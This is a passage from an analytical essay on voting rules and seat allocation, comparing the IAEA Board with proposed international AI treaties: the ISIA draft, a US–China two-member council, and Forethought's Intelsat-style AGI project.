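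The second condition comes from a dispute about Israel, which belonged to no area. Kuwait, writing for the Arab states in 1998, said they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a lasting peace in the region. At that time the text required only a two-thirds majority of the Conference to approve the list. In June 1999 Slovenia proposed raising this to 90% and requiring consensus within any area affected by a later change, which gave the Arab states most of the protection they had asked for.

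Even if the amendment received all the acceptances it needs, it could still fail because a small number of states blocked the list. Four could do so if all 35 Board members voted, and 19 could do so at a Conference of 180 states.

### States that belong to no area

No such list officially exists. When Mayhew asked several governments whether there was a draft, some said there were several, and others said that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive.

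The chairman's package of 1997 included a list that grouped states by geographical proximity and put both Israel and Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia area. In a more recent paper, the Group of Friends of Arealess States, which campaigns for states that belong to no area, suggested placing Israel in Western Europe and Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe.

The IAEA secretariat does not decide which area a state belongs to, and no area has to admit an applicant. Kazakhstan counted 17 states without an area in 2023. That year the Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the regional groups to be flexible. The Group of Friends later proposed, without success, that a regional group that ignored an applicant should forfeit one nomination for an elected seat on a single occasion, and that a state without an area could take the seat.

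Kazakhstan had been trying to join a regional group for more than 30 years. Just before the 2025 Conference, it announced that it would stand for the Far East's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. The regional groups normally settle these turns among themselves, so an open contest threatened to disrupt the Conference. After negotiations on the Conference floor, the states involved agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless anyone objected before the Board's November meeting. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision on its own case, so that any objector would have to reject it by name. Kazakhstan was admitted to the group, and the Philippines took the seat.

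Kazakhstan succeeded because it could threaten a contest that others wanted to avoid. The twelve states still without an area have no such leverage, although the agency's inspections and decisions affect them too.

### How South Africa lost its designated seat

South Africa had held a designated seat since 1957, and the Board designated it again in 1976. At the Conference in Rio de Janeiro that September, 24 states proposed a resolution asking the Board to review this decision. The text, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), called the apartheid government unacceptable as Africa's representative and said that South Africa had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. The IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977) shows that the Conference adopted the resolution without a vote, although some members had reservations.

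South Africa protested the same day. It argued in *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (IAEA, 1976) that Article VI sets only two criteria, nuclear advancement and location, and that no resolution of the Conference could change the Board's duty to apply them.

The next year the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa. Egypt already held a two-year floating seat, which it had won in Rio, and its designation under Article VI freed that seat, according to an IAEA memorandum of 28 September 1977. The memorandum's list of continuing and newly designated members does not include South Africa. The Conference then elected Senegal to Egypt's former floating seat.

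South Africa probably had the better claim to the seat on technology alone. It was due to open two nuclear power plants from 1981, and Zaire's delegate, who supported the resolution, mentioned South Africa's uranium enrichment plants. But only the Board makes that judgement.

South Africa's removal from the Board in 1977 weakens the European Union's position that Article VI settles the question of Russia's seat. The Board then took account of the South African government's conduct, or at least of whether other states in the region accepted that government. Removing Russia would still be much harder. To replace South Africa, the Board only had to judge another African state more advanced. To remove Russia, it would have to find that Russia was no longer among the ten most advanced members in the world, and also no longer the most advanced in Eastern Europe.

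Excluding a state that the agency inspects also carries a risk. South Africa warned in 1976 that ignoring the Statute would undermine the legal authority on which safeguards depend. In 1979 the Conference rejected its delegates' credentials, which kept them out of the session. During the debate the Director General reminded the Conference that the IAEA had been inspecting South Africa's only operating reactor since 1965 and would also inspect the two power plants.

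South Africa held its first democratic elections in 1994. Abdul Samad Minty, who became the country's governor on the IAEA Board, later recalled that his government had chosen him to serve there in 1995. South Africa has since regained Africa's designated seat.

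## The ISIA draft: five permanent Security Council members and ten elected states

The ISIA draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the full text and the drafters' notes on each article. States that joined would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. The draft's limits on training runs and chips closely resemble those in the later US–China draft.

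The drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. They offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to rewrite it, so some of its gaps are probably details left for later.

### The Board in Article III

Article III gives the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) the same three organs as the OPCW: a Plenary, a Board and a secretariat. The Board has 15 members with one vote each. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Plenary elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year, with "equitable geographic representation".

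The ISIA draft calls the five reserved seats "designated", but in practice they are permanent, because nobody would review whether the five states still deserved them. The five could change only if states amended the treaty or changed the permanent membership of the Security Council. Changing the Council's permanent membership would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five would have to ratify.

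The composition of the ISIA's Board is much closer to that of the Security Council than to that of the IAEA's Board, which the drafters say was their model. The main difference from the Council is that no member of the ISIA's Board has a veto.

### What the Board decides

| Decision | Majority | Votes that pass it if all 15 vote | Votes that block it if all 15 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspections | simple | 8 | 8 |
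| Changes to training limits | simple | 8 | 8 |
| Findings that a state broke the treaty, and penalties | simple | 8 | 8 |
| Recommendations to the Plenary on budget and policy | simple | 8 | 8 |
| Choice or recall of the director | two-thirds | 10 | 6 |
| Exemptions from the training limits | two-thirds | 10 | 6 |

With only eight votes, the Board can require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres.

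The ISIA draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. Under Article IX of the convention, an inspection that a state requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Board (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it. The ISIA draft instead requires a majority of its own Board to approve the inspection. Nothing in the draft's Article III or Article X, which covers inspections, prevents a Board member from voting on an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, which gives it another way to cause delay. It has to open the site within 24 hours, and the Board can approve at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state unless it votes to change that limit.

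In an emergency, the director can change a training limit for up to thirty days before the Board has to approve the change, as in the US–China draft. The Board seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting.

Under Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, two-thirds of the Board can exempt training runs from the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the director also considers the activity safe. This conflicts with Article III, which requires only a simple majority for every decision except the choice or recall of the director. The more specific rule would probably prevail, but a final treaty should make this clear.

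The Board also has more control over the director than the boards it is modeled on. At the IAEA, the plenary must approve the Board's choice of Director General, and at the OPCW the plenary makes the appointment. The ISIA's Board appoints the director without the plenary's approval. Recalling a director takes the same two-thirds majority as appointing one, so six of the fifteen members could keep a compliant director in office until the end of the four-year term.

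### What the five can do together

When all 15 members vote, the five permanent members cannot pass or block anything by themselves. They are three votes short of a simple majority and one vote short of blocking a two-thirds decision.

The five permanent members can block decisions that require a two-thirds majority if one elected member votes with them or abstains. For example, if the five oppose a candidate for director and one elected member abstains, the candidate can win at most nine votes. That falls short whether the Board requires two-thirds of the 14 votes cast or two-thirds of all 15 members.

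The quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or ten members. The ten elected members could meet without the five permanent ones, but if any elected member also stayed away, the Board could decide nothing. Six members could therefore stop a challenge inspection by boycotting the meeting, although voting it down at full attendance would take eight. The IAEA's board has the same two-thirds quorum, but its 13 designated members could block a meeting on their own, because their absence would leave only 22 of the 24 members required.

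If the ten elected members agreed, they could replace the director even if all five permanent members objected, because ten members are enough for both a quorum and a two-thirds majority. Eight of them could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre.

However, the five would still have their vetoes at the Security Council. The drafters suggest that the Board could take serious cases there, and list an appeal to the Council among the steps that should normally come before Protective Actions. A permanent member could lose a vote on the ISIA's Board and then veto any UN sanctions that followed. Associated Press' *Portugal and Austria defeat Germany for seats on the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the Security Council's failure over Ukraine, Gaza and Iran to the Russian and American vetoes.

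### When only ten members attend

Low attendance by elected members makes the five permanent members much stronger. If all five attend with only five elected members and everyone votes, they need one elected member's support for an ordinary decision, which takes six votes, and two for a two-thirds decision, which takes seven. If no elected member supports them, the vote is tied at 5–5 and the proposal fails.

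Abstentions reduce these numbers further, because they do not count under the IAEA rules that the drafters say they followed. If one of the five elected members present abstains, the permanent members win an ordinary vote by 5–4. If three abstain, they win a two-thirds vote by 5–2. They could then approve an exemption for one of themselves without any elected member voting in favour, if the director considered it safe.

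That result depends on whether votes are counted against all 15 members, which the draft leaves unclear. Article IV requires a two-thirds vote "of the Executive Council" for an exemption, and Article X requires a majority of the same body for a challenge inspection. If these phrases refer to all 15 members, an exemption always needs ten votes and an inspection eight. With only ten members present, any one of them could then block an exemption, and any three could block an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this ambiguity by specifying a majority "of all its members".

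The stricter reading would be safer for exemptions, because a small meeting could not grant them. But it would be worse for inspections, because a state could delay one by persuading a few members not to attend. A final treaty could require two-thirds of all members for exemptions and a majority of those voting for inspections.

### How long a state would wait for a seat

If all 193 UN members joined the treaty, the 188 without permanent seats would compete for five seats a year. With equal turns, each would serve a two-year term about once every 38 years (188 ÷ 5 = 37.6), while the permanent members could vote on every decision. The equivalent interval for an ordinary IAEA member is about 15 years.

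The Security Council fills its ten elected seats on the same timetable, so its record gives some idea of how long states might wait for a seat. Kyrgyzstan joined the UN in 1992 and won its first seat in June 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat UN Security Council first time ever* (2026). Trinidad and Tobago, elected on the same day, last served in 1985–86. Sievers and Daws report in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022* that eighty UN members had never served at the start of 2000. They count 21 countries that have won a first seat since then, which leaves roughly 60 that have never served.

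Larger states get more than an equal share of the Security Council's elected seats. Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) notes that Japan has served for 24 years in total. Germany has served six terms since it joined the UN in 1973, and South Africa served three between 2007 and 2020. The African Group rotates its seats among subregions, but some of its members want to serve more often than the rotation allows. The Asia-Pacific Group has no established rotation.

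Unlike the UN Charter, Article III of the ISIA draft does not bar a retiring elected member from immediate re-election. A popular or powerful state could therefore win one term after another and lengthen the wait for other states in its region. The draft also lacks the OPCW's guarantee that every member has the right to serve on the Board by rotation.

### One way to divide the ten elected seats

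The drafters leave the regional division to an Annex A, which they have not written. The annex would have to define the regions, assign each state to one and set each region's number of seats. Article III also does not specify what majority a candidate needs in the Plenary. Candidates for the UN Security Council's elected seats need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 129 if all 193 UN members vote.

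The UN's five regional groups are an obvious starting point. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists all 193 members, so using it would avoid the IAEA's problem of states that belong to no area. Israel, for example, has been a permanent member of the Western European and Others Group since 2004. The United States formally belongs to no group but counts as part of that one in elections.

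The table leaves out the five permanent members and compares two ways of dividing the ten elected seats. One gives each group seats in proportion to its number of states, rounded to the nearest whole seat. The other uses the Security Council's division. The waits are the average number of years from the start of one term to the start of the next.

| Group | States | Seats by number of states | Wait (years) | Seats as on the Security Council | Wait (years) |
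|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 36 | 3 | 36 |
| Asia-Pacific | 53 | 3 | 35 | 2 | 53 |
| Eastern Europe | 22 | 1 | 44 | 1 | 44 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 33 | 2 | 33 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 1 | 52 | 2 | 26 |

The two methods differ by a single seat, which goes either to Asia-Pacific or to Western Europe and others. Under the Security Council's division, France, the United Kingdom and the United States would have six votes together with their group's two elected members and the one from Eastern Europe. That is enough to block a director or an exemption, or to deny a quorum. If the seat goes to Asia-Pacific, the same bloc would have five votes and need one more.

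The seat matters as much to Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Under the first method, these regions would have eight elected members between them, a majority of the Board even without China. Under the second, they would have seven and would need China or another member to reach a majority.

The members of these blocs would not always vote together. In 2026 the corresponding elected seats on the Security Council belong to Denmark, Greece and Latvia, all NATO allies of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. But Security Council Report expects tensions within the alliance to complicate cooperation on the Middle East in 2027. Russia and China would also often oppose the other three permanent members, and they would need four allies to block a two-thirds decision.

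Neither method counts the permanent seats against a region's share. If all 15 seats were divided among the regions by number of states, Western Europe and others would be due only two. The group already has three permanent members, so it would get no elected seats, and Germany, the Netherlands and Canada would be permanently excluded from the Board.

The regional division would be much easier to change than the five reserved seats. It is set out in an annex, which the Plenary can revise if the Board recommends it. Changing the reserved seats requires a treaty amendment that all parties accept, so any party could block it, including the five states that hold those seats. At the IAEA, by contrast, two-thirds of the members can change the composition of its Board.

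The drafters say the strict amendment rule protects the treaty against pressure to weaken it. That is a good reason to protect the ban on superintelligence, but it does not explain why the list of reserved seats needs the same protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Plenary review the Board's composition if a majority of the Board requests it.

### Do the right states have the five seats?

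The drafters chose the Security Council's five permanent members by analogy with nuclear weapons. The same five states are recognised as having nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The drafters argue that the NPT would probably have failed from the start if those states had not been central partners.

This is a weak argument even for nuclear weapons. The NPT took effect in 1970, but China and France did not join until 1992, so it was in force for more than twenty years without two of the five permanent members. The drafters say they are emulating the IAEA's Board, but the IAEA has never reserved seats for the permanent members as such. All five currently hold designated seats on that Board, formally because of their nuclear technology.

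The analogy fits AI less well, since only two of the five clearly lead in it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable AI models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Data Party THU's summary of the index, *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, lists one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom and none for Russia, though its figures may not be exact, since it gives China 31. By this measure, South Korea has a better claim to a reserved seat than France, Russia or the United Kingdom, and Canada has as good a claim as France or the United Kingdom. The count may understate British strength, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

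The choice of permanent members looks no better if seats should go to the states that make advanced chips possible. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the semiconductor supply chain, alongside a group of English-speaking countries that includes the United States. The ISIA draft reserves no seat for any of the four. They could stand for election, and Japan and Germany would probably win more often than most states, but they could not rely on winning. Germany lost its bid for a Security Council seat to Austria and Portugal in June 2026.

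The most important omission is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. China would almost certainly oppose giving it a seat. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects its facilities through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan would then accept inspection of its chip factories but have no vote on the rules. It would also need a special exception, because the draft allows only parties to the treaty to operate such factories.

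France, Russia and the United Kingdom therefore owe their reserved seats mainly to the settlement of 1945. A better argument for including them, which is not in the draft, is that all three have nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto, so other states could not easily force them to comply if they refused to join. But reserving seats for nuclear powers would also mean seats for India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. A state's power to obstruct a treaty is also a reason to bargain for its membership, but the bargain need not include a permanent seat.

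Under an IAEA-style rule, Russia would probably stay on the Board, since it might well qualify as the most advanced state in Eastern Europe. France and the United Kingdom would have to show that they were ahead of states such as South Korea and Japan. The drafters also mention starting with only the United States and China, an option Scher and colleagues took up in the US–China draft.

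## The US–China draft: a council of two states, each with a veto

In the US–China draft, the board is called the Executive Council. It starts with only two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, shares much of its text with the ISIA draft but drops that draft's 15-seat Board and its Plenary. Article III creates only the Executive Council and a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body.

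Scher and colleagues say their Board emulates the IAEA's, but the resemblance is slight because the IAEA's Board is far larger and gives no member a veto. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which they also cite, are a closer model, since each side checked the other's compliance for itself.

### How the two states decide

Article III contains two decision rules. The Board's own "proactive" decisions need consensus. The technical body's decisions need no vote, but any Board member can veto them. A state that does nothing therefore blocks a Board decision but lets a decision of the technical body stand.

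| Decision | Who makes it | What either state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspections | Board | prevent them |
| Findings that a state broke the agreement, and penalties | Board | prevent them |
| Appointment or recall of the director | Board | prevent it |
| Budget | Board | prevent it |
| Amendments | Board | prevent them |
| Routine changes to training limits | technical body | veto them |
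| Exemptions from the training limits | technical body, if the director considers the activity safe | veto them |
| Orders to pause a training run | technical body | veto them |

By the Banzhaf count, the United States and China have half the voting power each, and every other party has none.

The draft says the Board "initially" consists of the two states, but it has no separate procedure for adding others. Article XIV treats any fundamental change to the governance structure as an amendment, so both states would have to agree to a third member. That member would also get a veto, which would give the first two a reason to refuse. MIRI wrote in May 2026 that the Board might "perhaps ultimately" consist of only these two states.

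### A training run, step by step

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement and a laboratory there wants to train a model with 10^23 operations. That is ten times the level at which monitoring begins and a tenth of the level at which the ban begins. The largest chip cluster allowed outside a monitored facility would take about ten weeks to train the model.

1. Brazil reports the run to the technical body before it starts and supplies all the code, access to all the data and an estimate of the number of operations. The technical body can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access to the data.
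2. Inspectors representing the United States and China visit the facility. They check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's list of approved methods. Both states' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes.
3. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause.

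Brazil therefore needs permission from both the United States and China. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors and does not limit their grounds for refusing. Under the ISIA draft, published by If Anyone Builds It as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the agency itself approves the run, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period repeatedly, but a state can appeal against excessive delay.

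The ISIA would keep information about the laboratory's declared run confidential unless it found a violation. Under the US–China draft, the technical body would pass that information to the United States and China, where the laboratory's strongest competitors are based.

Article IV gives the power to approve training runs to the United States and China by name, not to Board members in general. If Japan joined the Board, Japanese inspectors would still have no say over training runs unless the Board also amended Article IV.

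An American laboratory would need the same two approvals, so China could block the laboratory's run before it began. China would have much less control once the run was under way, because the draft does not mention withdrawing an approval and the United States could veto an order to pause.

### An emergency change to a limit

If someone found a training method ten times as efficient as existing ones, runs just below 10^22 operations, which need no approval, might produce dangerous models. The director could then immediately lower the monitoring threshold to 10^21, on the ground that waiting would pose a security risk. The same emergency power covers the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.

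The new threshold would last thirty days, after which it would need the approval of both Board members. If either refused or failed to answer, the old threshold would return, and runs between 10^21 and 10^22 would again be exempt from oversight. On the ISIA's Board, a majority could keep the change in force.

Article III leaves unclear whether a Board member can veto an emergency change before the thirty days are up, as it can veto other decisions of the technical body. If it can, the director's emergency power would be of little use when either state objects. The article also leaves unclear whether the director can issue the same change again when it lapses. A director who kept doing so would be hard to remove, because both states must agree to a recall.

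### What the other parties can do, and who pays

Parties outside the Board have no vote on it, and there is no Plenary where they could vote instead. They do have some lesser rights. They can:

- join the Board's debates if it invites them, and receive the sensitive information they need to take part
- complain about another party or ask for a challenge inspection
- recommend amendments, which the Board is free to ignore
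- send a representative to the division of the technical body that defines restricted research
- attend a review conference every three years.

The research division is the only permanent body in which every party has a representative, and either Board member can veto its decisions.

Amendments take effect as soon as the Board agrees on them. The two states must send the other parties the text and explain it, but they could change those parties' obligations without their consent. The ISIA draft, by contrast, requires every party's consent to an amendment.

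Only Board members pay for the regular budget, and they decide how to divide the cost. In the ISIA draft, all parties contribute on a scale derived from the UN's. Exempting states without a vote seems fair, but the technical staff would depend on two governments for funding, and either government could hold up the budget.

### The case for a small Board

Scher and colleagues first justify this design by arguing that the agreement would fail without both states. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They think the two together could get nearly all other states to join by offering access to AI chips and, if that failed, imposing sanctions.

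Their second reason is that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer states have to approve changes. For example, if each member independently favours nine proposals in ten, two members will both favour 81% of proposals, five will all favour 59%, and fifteen will all favour only 21%. Real governments do not decide independently, but every additional veto makes agreement harder.

The first reason shows that both states must join, and probably that neither would join without strong protection against the other, but it does not rule out votes for others. Scher and colleagues do not insist on excluding others either. They expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI may join the Board, and they leave its membership to negotiation.

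A two-state Board would be faster than a larger one only while its members were on good terms. Either state could hold up an urgent inspection until it got its way on the budget. The ISIA's Board is larger but decides most questions by majority, so no single member can hold out for concessions. The argument that a smaller Board is faster rests on a comparison with a large Board that also decides by consensus.

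### When one of the two is the suspect

According to MIRI, a common objection to the agreement is that countries would cheat by running secret projects. Suppose the United States suspects that China is training a banned model in a hidden data centre. It can complain, and China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection, but the Board approves inspections only by consensus, so China can block it. China can also block a finding that it broke the agreement. If a third state suspected either country, that country could use its veto in the same way.

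Barring a suspected state from voting on its own case would not work on a Board of two, because its accuser would decide alone. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both members objected, which is close to the default in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Even after a veto, inspectors would remain at declared data centres, and the United States and China would each continue to gather their own intelligence. A veto would weaken verification most at undeclared sites, where a state would be most likely to cheat.

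The draft also relies on whistleblowers to reveal such sites, but its confidentiality rules conflict. One provision protects whistleblowers' identities except where disclosure is strictly necessary. Under another, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project could not be sure that the Chinese government wouldn't see the report.

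If the Board is deadlocked, Article XII gives the parties a more dangerous option. Any party with credible evidence can take Protective Actions, including military strikes, without the Board's prior approval. The Board reviews the action afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the Board can block a finding against itself. The parties promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but either the United States or China seems unlikely to keep this promise after a strike on its own territory.

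The other remedy is to withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 from its 1987 missile treaty with Moscow, citing Russian violations. The US–China draft requires a party to give 12 months' notice before leaving. Article III does not specify how the Board would work with only one of its two members, so the remaining state might govern the agreement alone.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat. If both governments feared superintelligence that much, the veto would matter less because they would have little reason to cheat or to protect anyone who did, but the design is weakest if one of them stops being afraid.

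### When the two agree

The two vetoes would not protect a third state when the United States and China agree. The Board would have to approve every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, and could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The Netherlands, for example, would have no vote on either, although it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

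The draft also allows for devices in chips that would let the Board switch the chips off if nobody could verify how they were being used. Since the Board acts by consensus, the United States and China could together switch off Dutch chips, but neither could switch off the other's without its consent. Taiwan would be in an even weaker position than the Netherlands, because China claims the island and could veto the Board's decisions about Taiwanese chip factories.

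Third states have a few protections. As in the ISIA draft, they have a say over which inspectors visit them, and there is a yearly limit on challenge inspections. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and states cannot use them to seize territory or change a government. But the United States and China can raise the limit on inspections, and they alone judge whether a Protective Action met these conditions.

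A state that leaves the agreement must disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to a place the Board approves, and it remains subject to Protective Actions. States that never join would find it hard to buy any chips. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter outsiders from building superintelligence. The same control would put heavy pressure on states to accept an agreement in which they had no vote.

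The United States and China could also relax the rules for themselves. A training run above 10^24 operations can be exempted if the director judges it safe and neither state vetoes the exemption. Because the two states choose the director and can dismiss a reluctant one, they could approve a joint project over the objections of every other party.

Amadori, who has proposed that middle powers act together on AI, counts a "permanent US and China singleton" among the dangers superintelligence poses to them. A singleton is a single power that nobody else can challenge. One reader's comment on *The Coalition* hopes for something similar, with the United States and China keeping human-level AI from everyone else and promising their allies a share of the benefits. The draft forbids both states to build superintelligence, but they could amend that prohibition without anyone else's consent.

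Requiring amendments and exemptions to have the support of a majority of the other parties, as well as the consent of both states, could reduce this danger without removing either veto. The Seabed Authority similarly requires support in several chambers. These decisions would take longer, but they are seldom as urgent as an inspection.

### The reply on authoritarian rule

When MIRI announced the draft in its *New Report*, it promised to consider whether the agreement could enable authoritarianism. Scher and colleagues address this concern in the conference version of their report, which came out in July 2026 and keeps the two-state Board. They accept that a government could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners,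 perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give societies time to set up better institutions first.

They add that many of the necessary powers already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting misuse through narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls.

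The comparison with a handful of company owners is a serious argument for some kind of halt, but a much weaker defence of this Board, because a halt under the ISIA draft would prevent the same concentration of power and give other states a vote. The reply also deals mainly with what governments might do at home, while Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors in organisations they consider high-risk. A researcher's own government could oversee the interviews but would have no vote on the Board that receives the reports.

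## Votes in proportion to investment: the Forethought proposal and its Intelsat model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies build superintelligence together, which the ISIA and US–China drafts would forbid. The project would first develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It would be called "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that set up a global system of communications satellites in the 1960s.

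The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the note. In a forum version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill 2026), he says he is sure that many of the details are wrong, but he gives exact figures so that readers can criticise them.

Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times the level where the US–China draft's ban begins. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project's Board would therefore control the most powerful AI systems as well as the rules for everyone else's. A state that controlled the Board could refuse a rival's training run while continuing the project's own.

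### Founders, later investors and outsiders

The proposal has nine founding members. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. MacAskill expects a small group to agree faster, and he wants the American allies to form a coalition before they approach Washington so that they can bargain harder.

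Taiwan is not a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a lower price in exchange for chip factories. China could also invest later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it.

Countries that stay outside would be "in good standing" if they kept to the training limit and did not attack members. They would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members could also buy the most advanced chips. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

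### How equity becomes votes

Votes follow equity, which means shares in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | yes |
| Later investors | 23% | only if the investor is a country |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | unclear |

The eight smaller founders would have just under 1.9% each if they divided their 15% equally. Later investors could buy their 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Countries in good standing would receive half of their 10% in equal shares and half in proportion to population. The proposal generally ties votes to equity, but its draft treaty text lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive.

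A country would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the Board. On current trends, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so 1% would be $10 billion. The free shares alone would not be enough for a seat, since even India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get only about 0.9% of the equity from them. New Zealand might miss out despite being a founder, because it would have about 0.2% if the eight founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies.

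Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values it gives its models, deploying a model, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. However, the treaty text in the note's appendix requires two-thirds of the votes but not the founders' agreement.

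### What the United States could do alone

With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass or block any ordinary decision, however the other members voted. MacAskill intends this because he thinks it makes the plan more feasible and decisions quicker. But his list of major decisions does not include permission for training runs outside the project or changes to the 10^27 limit, so the United States could probably approve its own companies' runs and refuse everyone else's.

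The United States could also block any major decision. Whether it could pass one alone depends on who buys the 23%, because companies' shares carry no votes. In the table, each percentage point of voting equity counts as one vote.

| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of the votes | Votes the US needs from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | yes | 52.0% | 14.7 of 48 |
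| Countries | no | 57.8% | 8 of 38 |
| Companies | yes | 67.5% | none |
| Companies | no | 77.6% | none |

If countries bought all the shares on offer and every share carried votes, the nine founders would have 67 of the 100 votes, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a decision. The other countries would have 33 and could not block a decision the founders agreed on. If one founder with an average share disagreed, the United States would need a vote or two from later investors or countries in good standing.

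If companies bought all the shares, the United States could pass major decisions alone under the treaty text, including amendments. It could also do so at the start, before any other country had invested. If countries in good standing had votes, the United States would keep two-thirds of the votes until countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. The threshold would be 11 points if countries in good standing had no votes.

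The requirement that six founders agree would close this gap. The United States would need five of its eight allies to pass a major decision, and any four of them could block it. If the United States had two-thirds of the votes, it would have about 25% of the power over major decisions by the Banzhaf count, and each ally would have about 9%, however little that ally had invested. Without the founders' rule, the allies would have no power over these decisions. The treaty text may omit the rule by oversight, but a final treaty would have to include it.

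### Intelsat's rule for important decisions

Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of West European states set up a committee to run its satellite system under an interim agreement. Comsat, a private company that the US government had created two years earlier, cast the American votes and managed the system.

Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 of the 100 votes, the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and 15 smaller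 members 18.4 together.

The committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets and the type of satellite system, needed at least 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so even with their support the United States needed at least four European votes.

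For some of these matters, including the type of satellite system and particular budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together could then supply exactly the votes the United States needed, while the United Kingdom's 8.4 fell just short. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that this stopped the Europeans from blocking a decision indefinitely. The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

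New members could receive up to 17% of the votes in total, which would reduce existing members' shares in proportion. At that limit the United States would still have had a majority, with 50.6 votes (61 × 0.83). Canada, Australia and Japan together would have had only 7.1, so even after the 60 days the United States would have needed the support of at least one European or new member.

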